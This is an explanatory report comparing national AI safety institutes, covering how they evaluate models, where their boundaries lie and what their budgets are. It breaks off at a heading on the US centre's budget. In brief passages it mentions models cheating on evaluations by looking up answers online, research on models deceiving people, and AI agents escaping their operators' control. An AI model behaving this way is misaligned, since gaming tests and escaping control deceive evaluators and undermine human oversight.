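# Measuring and comparing the capacity of national AI safety institutes

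## What AI safety institutes do and what capacity means

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models or directs such testing. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies, which have various official names. Their staff try to find out what a new model can do (such as break into a computer network or help someone make a chemical weapon), how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes this testing as central to the early institutes' work and sorts the rest into research, standards and cooperation. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers when that paper was written. The EU's AI Office does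 similar testing but is also a regulator.

### How the institutes arose

The model for national AI safety institutes came from the UK. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The prime minister announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, described the institute as a more permanent form of the taskforce. The institute's mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

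The UK institute's launch coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the United States announced its own institute. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published by the UK institute, records that on the second day a number of countries and the leading AI companies agreed that it was important to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. Japan set up its institute in February 2024.

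The International Network came next. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and agreed to launch a network of publicly backed institutes. The members first met in San Francisco that November, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) dates the launch to that meeting. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya was added after the Seoul summit, and Germany and Italy, which had signed there, were no longer listed by November. India is not a member. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

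The two founding institutes have new names as well. The British one has been the AI Security Institute (AISI) since 14 February 2025. Its own website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its GOV.UK page places it in the Cabinet Office. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a White House campaign that this change is in line with. Most of the institute's published tests use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

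### Frontier models and evaluations

The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, which the governments at Bletchley defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, so an institute that could test the best models of 2024 thoroughly may be unable to do the same for those of 2026, even if it has lost no staff or money. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no consensus on what counts as a frontier model or on the steps that testing involves.

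An evaluation is a structured test of a model. In some evaluations, software automatically asks the model hundreds of questions and a program, often another AI model, grades the answers. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a target computer, and works through many steps alone. In red teaming, human experts probe the model's abilities or try to get round its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only other tools, such as internet search. Roughly, the methods later in this list provide more information about real-world danger and take more human effort.

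### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the US centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and published enough of the set-up for readers to follow the work from start to finish (CAISI, 2026).

An evaluation begins before staff have the model, when they decide what they want to know, choose or build the tasks, and fix the scoring. CAISI committed in advance to its overall suite of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules), so it could not pick them by their results. The nine benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and included a private programming test that CAISI had built itself. The UK institute, AISI, prepares even more. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes staff writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results,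 before they start on the model. This preparation takes specialists' time that a count of models tested does not measure.

The institute then needs access to the model. DeepSeek publishes V4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so CAISI could run it given enough compute, in this case cloud servers with high-end graphics chips. Access to a closed model has to come from its developer. The UK institute wants much more access than an ordinary customer gets: a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch other safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Without that access, a tester whose request for help with an attack is refused learns something about the model's safeguards but little about its underlying ability.

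Testers next check that the model is running properly. CAISI reran a set of graduate-level science questions and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. This check matters because compressed weights, software bugs or a hosting company's settings can weaken a model in ways that are hard to spot in the overall results, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

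The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. Staff vary the instructions, the tools and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. They have to do this on different tasks from the ones they will report, or they end up tuning the model to the test. The guide suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. For DeepSeek, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings with reasoning at maximum, and ran the multi-step tasks with a standard agent program from Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Elicitation takes skilled staff and compute, and it has no obvious end point.

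The full run mostly requires compute. Testers start with small batches to catch errors, then run every task, often several times because the model's answers vary. They also cap the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may process on each task. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task for the hacking benchmark and its private programming test, and 500,000 for another programming test.

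Even an automated evaluation needs staff at the end to read what happened. Models misunderstand instructions, refuse without saying so plainly, or cheat, for example by looking up the answers online. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff also have to check automatic graders against human judgement.

The last step is analysis. CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results at once places every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, give or take 28, against 1,260 for the strongest American model in the comparison, and CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap had appeared to be about two months.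 This difference helps show why a government might want its own testers.

How long testing takes depends on how sure the institute wants to be. In the UK institute's 2024 pilot scheme, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they found something worrying, a second tier with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing took another week or two, and a third, with full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, could take several weeks. Before a release, the developer's launch date limits how many tiers the testers can complete. An institute with few people may never get beyond the first. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

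### What capacity means

An institute's capacity is its ability to answer a stated question about a stated model, to a stated standard of certainty, in a stated time. "Can this institute test frontier models?" has no useful answer until someone specifies all four.

A case from July 2026 shows how the parts of capacity can conflict. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They also gave the model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that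 would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. That is a good answer to have after seven days about whether the model is close to the best at hacking. The two institutes had a lot of capacity to assess hacking that week, but the assessment did not cover biological weapons, so readers cannot tell from it how much capacity they had to assess that risk.

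Capacity in this sense is hard to observe directly, so people use indicators. These fall into four classes:

- Inputs are what an institute has to work with: money, people and compute. The UK institute, for example, advertises more than 100 technical staff.
- Permissions are what others allow it to do. They include agreements with developers for access to models, and any legal power to demand that access. The US centre works through voluntary agreements.
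- Outputs are what it produces, such as tests, reports, software and guidance.
- Effects are what changes as a result, for instance a developer repairing a safeguard or a government altering a policy.

Inputs and permissions limit what an institute could find out, and neither makes up for a lack of the other. A hundred engineers can't test a closed model if its developer won't give them access. Outputs are better evidence of capacity, since a published test proves that the institute could do at least that much, though it may have done other work that it kept confidential. Effects are presumably what governments want, but they are the weakest guide to capacity because they depend on whether others act on the institute's work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the institute's findings with strengthening safeguards in real systems. That may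 well be right, but it is the government's own account, and an outsider can rarely tell which fixes a company would have made anyway.

### Why people compare institutes, and how comparisons go wrong

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the participants backed efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". A government could satisfy that wording with a large testing laboratory or a small research grant, so other governments have reason to ask whether they are all contributing something similar. CSIS argued that the Network could save its members money by dividing up the work and avoiding duplicate research. Dividing the work only helps if each member knows what the others can do and trusts their results enough not to repeat the tests.

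One reason the comparisons go wrong is that the figures cover different things. In an early table of funding, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for the UK, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the US, €46.5 million in set-up money for the EU's AI Office, and $37 million for Singapore. The Singapore figure dated from 2022, before the government designated the centre concerned as its safety institute. Ranking these sums would be meaningless because they cover different periods and kinds of money, and the European sum belongs to a body that also regulates a market. Counts of tests are also hard to compare. The International Network uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and notes that others use the word for the whole exercise, so CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 could count as one evaluation or nine.

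Careful bookkeeping can fix much of that, but equal figures can still stand for different abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides the clearest evidence. The UK institute ran the same models on the same hacking tasks with different token limits. It measured each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, the horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Two institutes using these different limits could test that model on identical tasks, each add one evaluation to its annual total, and report time horizons that differ sixfold. On the simulated network attack mentioned above, no model the institute tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester limited to 3 million would have accurately reported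 that every model failed.

Compute is only one source of such gaps. CAISI notes that its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. There is also no standard correction, because the effect of a limited budget varies by task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model the UK institute tried stopped improving within its usual budget, so an underfunded tester's scores would be only slightly too low there but far too low on hacking.

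## How institutes differ in design and why it affects comparison

The meaning of an institute's funding, staff and testing figures depends on what the institute includes. A government can put its model testers in one directorate, spread them across four agencies, or pay universities to do the work. The same amount of testing would produce very different figures in each case.

### The first-wave typology

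In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues made an early attempt to classify the institutes. They called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and identified three defining traits. First, these institutes are governmental. This helps them negotiate with developers, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks stricter rules later, and it can give them access to sensitive information from other agencies. Second, they are technical, with specialists at their core. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for research on using debate between AI systems to check their answers. Third, they focus on safety, meaning severe risks from the most advanced models.

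In the typology, first-wave institutes also have no regulatory powers, are not large bureaucracies, and handle only part of their governments' work on AI. Araujo and colleagues thought these limits had kept the institutes quick and out of political fights.

Evaluations are part of all three functions that the paper names: research, standards and cooperation. At the time, research was mostly practical work on how to test models, with some work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. On standards, the paper distinguishes developing a method that others might adopt from setting an official standard. Only the US and the EU had concrete plans to set official standards. Cooperation covered agreements with companies and other governments, the AI summits, and an international scientific report on AI safety that the British institute managed.

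Even the first wave of institutes differed greatly. By October 2024 only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan's institute, which the country had announced would do no research and development, seemed likely to adopt tests that others had written. The UK institute left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads.

Other bodies fell outside the first wave. The EU AI Office regulates the whole European AI market, a much broader and stronger mandate than the first-wave institutes had. Singapore gave an existing research centre the new role, and there was too little information to tell whether the centre had really changed. Canada's plans looked similar to the first wave's, but the government had said nothing publicly about its progress. France put more weight on innovation, and Araujo and colleagues wondered whether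 it would start a second wave that might appeal to developing countries. They also set aside the Chinese AI Safety Network, which had little visible government involvement and no website in Chinese.

The paper still groups the European, Singaporean, Canadian and French bodies with the safety institutes because other analysts had done so, some of the governments described them that way, and in practice they acted as safety institutes internationally. These are sensible reasons to include a body in international meetings, but they aren't evidence that it can test a model.

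### How well the typology fits in late 2026

The typology has mostly held up on legal powers. The UK institute still cannot compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The government has not ruled out new rules, however. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a Commons committee in September that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

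It is less clear whether access to models is voluntary in the US. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Outsiders can't easily check this because the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even if the think tank is right, the order gives the US centre itself no power to demand a model.

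The focus on safety describes the US centre less well than it did. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, still lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But it also lists assessing international competition in AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The three functions remain a more accurate description of the centre. For instance, it is still drafting guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure uplift.

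A bigger problem is that these traits no longer distinguish institutes from one another. In June 2026, Germany decided to create an institute that is governmental and technical, with an expressly non-regulatory mandate (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). By these traits it belongs with the first wave, but it began as a "virtual" institution that draws on existing capacity at two regulators, which is very different from the British set-up.

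CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by a European think tank, sorts institutes into new bodies and repurposed ones. It suggests that new bodies move faster. For example, the British institute published its first progress report after 81 days, while the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. But it also reports that Singapore's repurposed centre had already red-teamed a frontier model, so a body's origin doesn't predict its speed very well. Asking who runs the tests is more useful for comparing capacity.

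### Institutes with their own testers

Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its employees design and run tests themselves. Staff numbers come closer to measuring capacity under this design than under any other, because many of the people counted could start work on a new model immediately.

The institute's spending is a less precise guide to its capacity. Its total budget includes grants to outside researchers, so it overstates what the institute spends on its own testing. Because the institute is a directorate, its spending is part of a ministry's accounts. Ministries change, so anyone tracking that spending from year to year may have to look in a different set of accounts. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a September letter from the chair of a select committee, is addressed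 to the AI minister at both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Under the British design, the institute's headcount leaves out people elsewhere in government who help with AI safety. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website names two partners, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate research funder, also has its own programme on AI safety. Araujo and colleagues cite this as perhaps the clearest example of expertise outside an institute.

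Australia's institute, which the government announced in November 2025, has a similar design. It sits inside the industry department and also has no power to demand models.

The US centre also employs testers, but it sits inside NIST, a standards agency that does a good deal of other AI work. Slides from NIST (2026) show the centre next to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs a separate AI programme. In 2024 NIST also had a project, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, that planned to evaluate models but was not part of the institute. Crediting the centre with every NIST AI guideline or test would therefore overstate its output.

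Counting only the centre's own work causes a larger error in the other direction, because the centre leads only the government's unclassified evaluations. Under the June 2026 order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not name the centre and mentions NIST's director only as someone to consult. The centre's published reports therefore show only part of what the American government can find out about a model, and outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

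The boundary between the centre and the rest of the government is also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that two White House officials co-manage the centre and that there is a plan to move three of its senior staff to the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and judges whether a model meets it. It proposes assessments by outside research centres that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. If the government did this, still more of the country's testing would happen outside the body that represents it abroad.

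### Secretariats, funders and research hosts

Japan's institute is a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. It mainly brings together knowledge from ministries, companies and universities, surveys test methods, and writes guidance, such as its guide to red teaming. It relies on cooperation and cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

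This design leads Japan's institute to produce many documents, meetings and partnerships for its size. Counting those would overstate Japan's ability to test a new model quickly. The secretariat's staff count would understate that ability, because it leaves out specialists elsewhere in the public sector. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, builds large Japanese language models, and people who can train a model probably have many of the skills needed to test one.

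Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with a small office in the federal innovation department, but two other organisations run much of the work. CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, runs a programme in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute has no regulatory powers.

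Counting papers and affiliated researchers makes a funding programme look large, but even a very good researcher with a three-year grant to study how models deceive people has no duty to drop that work when a new model comes out. Budget totals are also misleading because they don't separate grants from the salaries of government testers. For Canada, the key measure is how much of the work the government can redirect at short notice, which neither the budget nor the list of researchers shows.

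Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government set up the centre in 2022 for research on trust in digital technology and designated it as the country's safety institute two years later. Because a university hosts the centre, a count of its capacity includes publications and students, some of them from its older work. The same count misses much of Singapore's practical testing. CFG also lists the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that regulates telecoms and media, and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools. The centre itself has no legal power over developers, whatever powers the agency has in its own field.

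South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory, in November 2024. ETRI can lend it engineers, computers and office services that a new body would need years to build up, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this the institute can use. Counting all of ETRI's resources makes the institute look enormous, while counting only staff contracted to the institute itself understates its capacity.

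South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis and places safety duties on developers of the largest models. Those developers report to the science ministry, not the institute. The correct entry under "legal powers" in a comparison table would therefore be yes for South Korea but no for its institute.

### A regulator with a safety unit

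The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. Araujo and colleagues described one of its units as dedicated to AI safety. Other units work on areas such as regulation and innovation.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act formally gives these powers to the Commission, which acts through the office. The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model for this evaluation through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A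 developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other institute discussed here has comparable powers, but the office can make little use of its access without people who can test the models.

The office's powers also have limits that affect comparison. Pralle and colleagues note that the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, and that each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The office's duties include no exact equivalent of a British or American test of whether a model helps attackers break into government networks, though the office may well run similar tests for its own purposes. This gap is part of the argument for a separate German institute.

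The office's total staff and budget greatly overstate its testing capacity, because most of a regulator's work is not testing. Its legal powers can also make it look more capable than it is, if readers assume that a right to evaluate models means evaluations are happening. But counts of published tests probably understate what it does, because evaluations in an enforcement case may stay confidential. The office has also put some of its technical work out to tender, so some of its testers work for other organisations.

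CFG argued in 2024 that the office was not a safety institute because its remit was broad, it had regulatory powers, and the Commission had given it the role of an institute only after setting it up. CFG also cited the slow hiring mentioned above, but that is weak evidence about the office two years later. The structural points are still true, and the office's enforcement powers have strengthened the one about regulation. These points make the office as a whole the wrong thing to compare with the British institute, though they don't show that it can't test models. The office's safety unit, together with any contractors it uses, would be a better match.

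### Networks of existing bodies

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes France's institute as a group of four existing bodies rather than a separate organisation. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help. The institute itself has no powers over AI developers, though its members keep any powers they already had.

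Staff numbers are hard to establish for an institute made up of four member bodies. A count could give zero, because the institute is not a legal entity, or several thousand, if it includes everyone at the four bodies. Neither number is very useful for comparison. The institute's spending is also hard to identify, because each member funds its share from a budget that covers many other things. Some of its output may be missed too, when a member publishes a test under its own name.

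India announced a safety institute in January 2025 with a hub-and-spoke design. The hub belongs to the government's IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are universities and other research bodies that take on projects. The institute has no regulatory powers. Its list of well-known partner universities makes it look broad without showing how many people at each one work on testing, or whether any of them have tested a frontier model. A comparison limited to hacking or weapons tests may also miss some Indian work, because AI in health, education and agriculture is prominent in the discussion in India, as Araujo and colleagues noted.

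China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025. It brings together universities, laboratories and state-linked research organisations, and represents China in talks with foreign institutes. Counting its members' staff would greatly inflate China's capacity, but looking only at the association would miss the state's own role in testing. TC260, a Chinese standards body, has published technical requirements for testing generative AI on subjects including ethnic discrimination, trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The country's internet regulator uses security assessments when deciding whether a public AI service may operate. Much of this testing concerns political content, which a British or American institute would not test for, so only some of it belongs in a comparison.

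### Where to draw the boundary

In all these cases, anyone counting an institute's people, money or tests must first decide which units, grants and partners belong to it. This is the institutional boundary problem. A choice that seems to matter little for one country can change another country's figures a hundredfold.

Germany's new AI safety institute started with capacity from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, both of which have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will withhold confidential information from the institute because the network agency could use it to ask the European Commission to act against them. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two regulators. If Germany followed that advice, an analyst could no longer count the regulators' experts and the institute's confidential access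 as one pool of capacity, even if the institute and the regulators shared an office.

A workable rule is to compare institutes by function. The analyst first defines the function, such as testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The analyst then counts only units that did this work in the past year and for which the government could choose the model, set the deadline and see the full results. Units that meet these criteria count regardless of their name or who employs their staff. The analyst leaves out parts of the official institute that do other work.

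Staff count toward capacity only for the share of their time they spend on the function. If unit *i* has nᵢ people who do some testing and they spend an average fraction tᵢ of their time on it, the total in full-time equivalents is the sum of nᵢ × tᵢ over all units. For example, if a hypothetical network of four agencies has 6,000 employees, and 40 of them spend a quarter of their time testing models, its testing capacity is 10 full-time equivalents. Counting only the institute's own employees would give zero, and counting everyone the member agencies employ would give 6,000.

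The same rule would raise the figures for some real institutes and lower them for others. It would remove grants for independent research from the British figures and much of the academic programme from the Canadian ones. For the EU AI Office, it would count only the safety unit and contracted testers. The US figures would gain the NSA's model testing and lose the time the centre's staff spend on trade competition. In Singapore, testers at the government agency would count alongside those at the university. An analyst should still report the official institute's own figure next to the adjusted one, because the official figure is easier to check and some readers will disagree with the adjustments.

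The obvious objection is that the rule lets a state claim almost any agency. Every large government has a cybersecurity service and a few defence laboratories, and most have universities with good machine learning departments. An official who wants a higher ranking could say that all of them test AI, or would in an emergency. Counting only the body with the official name at least makes it clear what to measure.

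Counting institutes by name is also unreliable, because an existing body can be given the title. Singapore designated an existing centre as its institute, and the European Commission gave the AI Office the role in much the same way. The functional rule is stricter than going by name if whoever makes a claim has to prove it. A unit should count only when there is evidence of a particular test, including which model was tested, when, by whom and by what method. Promises of help in an emergency would not count, and two institutes that share a team would have to split its time between them.

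This is biased against governments that test in secret. I think that is acceptable for most countries, because a government that feels underrated can publish a little more, while an inflated claim is hard for outsiders to disprove. It works badly for the United States, where the order itself classifies the benchmarking.

A comparison table is most accurate if it lists American classified testing as "unknown" in a separate column, next to a figure for the unclassified work that outsiders can check.

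## Budgets

The UK institute has about eight times as much money as the US centre, but about 1.4 times as much as NIST has for all its work on AI. The second comparison raises the boundary problem again, because it includes NIST work outside the centre. Budgets are also hard to compare because one government's figure may be a promise for the next five years while another's is cash that an agency has already paid out.

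### From announcement to spending

A budget figure can be the amount announced, requested, authorised, appropriated or spent. In 2026, people cited figures for the US centre ranging from $10 million to $100 million a year, and much of that spread comes from mixing figures from different stages of the budget process.

An announced sum is money that a government has publicly promised. It may be new money or part of a larger sum that another minister announced months earlier.

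A requested sum is what the executive has asked the legislature to approve. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows a request to raise the US centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A request like this takes a long time to be funded. NIST asks its parent department, the department asks the White House budget office, and the president sends the result to Congress, where the House and Senate write separate versions and must then reconcile them.

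Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write the US centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but a committee vote does not make law, so the $20 million was not yet authorised. Authorisation sets a level of funding for a programme in law but supplies no money. Congress does that in a later vote, which may be for less.

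An appropriated sum is money that the legislature has approved for an agency to use. Roll Call reports that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, so the figure is a maximum.

Spending is the last stage, and American accounts record it in two steps. An agency first "obligates" money by making a binding commitment, such as signing a contract, and may pay the bill much later. The amount obligated in a year can differ widely from the amount appropriated. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, Congress appropriated $51.0 million for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2025, and NIST obligated $38.2 million of it. For 2026 the appropriation was $56.0 million, but NIST put its obligations at $70.0 million, apparently because most of the unused money carried over. Between those two years, the programme grew by 10 per cent measured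 by appropriations and by 83 per cent measured by obligations.

In Britain, a department plans its allocations, Parliament votes money each year, and the accounts later show the "outturn", meaning what the department spent. The main official source for the UK institute is a set of research budget plans up to 2029/30 from the science ministry, DSIT (2025), which warns that its figures are a guide and may not match outturn. The ministry allows itself to move money between years and to take it from programmes that underspend. These plans are probably firmer than an American request, because a British government normally controls the vote in Parliament.

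### Making two figures comparable

Once the stage is clear, an analyst can turn a headline sum into a yearly one with a short formula:

A = (T − S − G) ÷ (n × e) + K

Here T is the total in local currency, S is one-off set-up money, G is grants the institute passes on to others, n is the number of years, e is the amount of local currency that buys one dollar, and K is the yearly dollar value of help the institute gets for free. The result, A, is roughly what the institute can spend on its own work in a year. For most institutes at least one of these terms is unknown, and leaving it visibly blank is better than treating it as zero.

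Converting multi-year budgets to annual figures often changes a comparison most. Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, which averages C$10 million, or roughly US$7 million, a year. That is less than the American centre's $10 million a year, although the Canadian total is several times larger. The Canadian average assumes even spending, but new bodies tend to spend little at first and more once they have hired people. Financial years also start at different times. Britain's 2026/27 year began in April 2026 and the American fiscal year 2026 ended that September, so the two share only six months.

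Set-up money covers one-time costs, such as an institute's first servers and the recruitment of its first staff. Counting it as yearly income makes a new institute look richer than it is. Leaving it out understates the resources of older institutes, because test suites and software keep their value after the year they were paid for. The British institute has been building such tools since 2023, and a new institute with the same budget would have to write its own or borrow them. Borrowing is common. For example, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 with the UK institute's free software, so some British spending added to American capacity without appearing in any American budget.

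Grants are subtracted from the total because the institute has handed over control of the work. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million British fund that gives outside researchers up to £200,000 per project. If the whole fund came out of one year's £60 million, the institute would have £55 million left for its own work. The deduction would matter far more in Canada, where outside organisations run much of the research.

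Budgets can be converted at the market exchange rate, which shows what the money would buy abroad, or at purchasing power parity, a rate that equalises the price of a standard basket of goods and shows what the money buys at home. Neither rate entirely suits an AI institute, which pays salaries and rent locally but buys much of its cloud computing at international prices. One solution is to convert local spending at purchasing power parity and computing at the market rate. Suppose that a British institute with £60 million spends 60 per cent of it locally and 40 per cent on computing, that £0.69 buys in Britain what $1 buys in America, and that the market rate is £0.7472 to the dollar. The budget is then worth 36/0.69 + 24/0.7472, or about $84 million, against $80 million at the market rate alone.

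The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity hardly affects a comparison of British and American budgets, but it matters a great deal for India, where a rupee buys roughly four times as much as its dollar value at the exchange rate would buy in America. Converting an Indian institute's whole budget at purchasing power parity would overstate its capacity, however, because people who can test frontier models have job offers from companies that pay international salaries.

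Help in kind, which includes staff on loan, a host's offices, time on a public supercomputer and free use of a company's models, is the hardest term to estimate. It is sensible to value it at what the institute would otherwise have paid, which may be well below the list price of the help if the institute would have bought less.

### The British institute's money

Britain began funding this work in April 2023, before the institute existed, with an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. DSIT's current plans provide £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations".

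This is a cut of 9 per cent followed by a freeze. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million bought in 2026/27. The accompanying press release, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, makes this easy to miss because it lists the institute's £240 million in a package that it presents as a real-terms rise. The ministry's research budget as a whole does rise in real terms.

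Civil Service World's *Spending Review* shows that the £240 million was already part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan before it reappeared in October 2025 within the £55 billion for research. That £55 billion came out of an £86 billion total from the same review. Anyone who adds up British announcements on AI safety is likely to count this money more than once.

The plans changed on 24 October, when the government, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), promised the institute "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards. The Budget four days later included the same money, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists as part of a package of more than £700 million. The institute's share of that package is at most about a sixth. The rest includes £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a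 new National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor AI agents that escape their operators' control. These are separate from the institute, although some of their testers might one day count under a functional definition of capacity.

The Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although the same announcement describes a programme of research on jobs as "£10 million per year". Koopman repeats the sum without a period, and so does the Reuters report, Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The timing makes a large difference to the institute's yearly budget:

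| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Total per year, with the planned £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| one year | £120 million | £180 million |
| two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| four years | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years is a natural guess for the £120 million, because the existing plans run for three financial years after the current one. If all of it arrives by March 2030, the budget will average £90 million a year over the four years from 2026/27. But the Treasury may intend a longer period. Until it publishes a yearly breakdown, the safest description is £60 million a year in existing plans, plus £120 million on an unknown timetable.

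### The American centre's money

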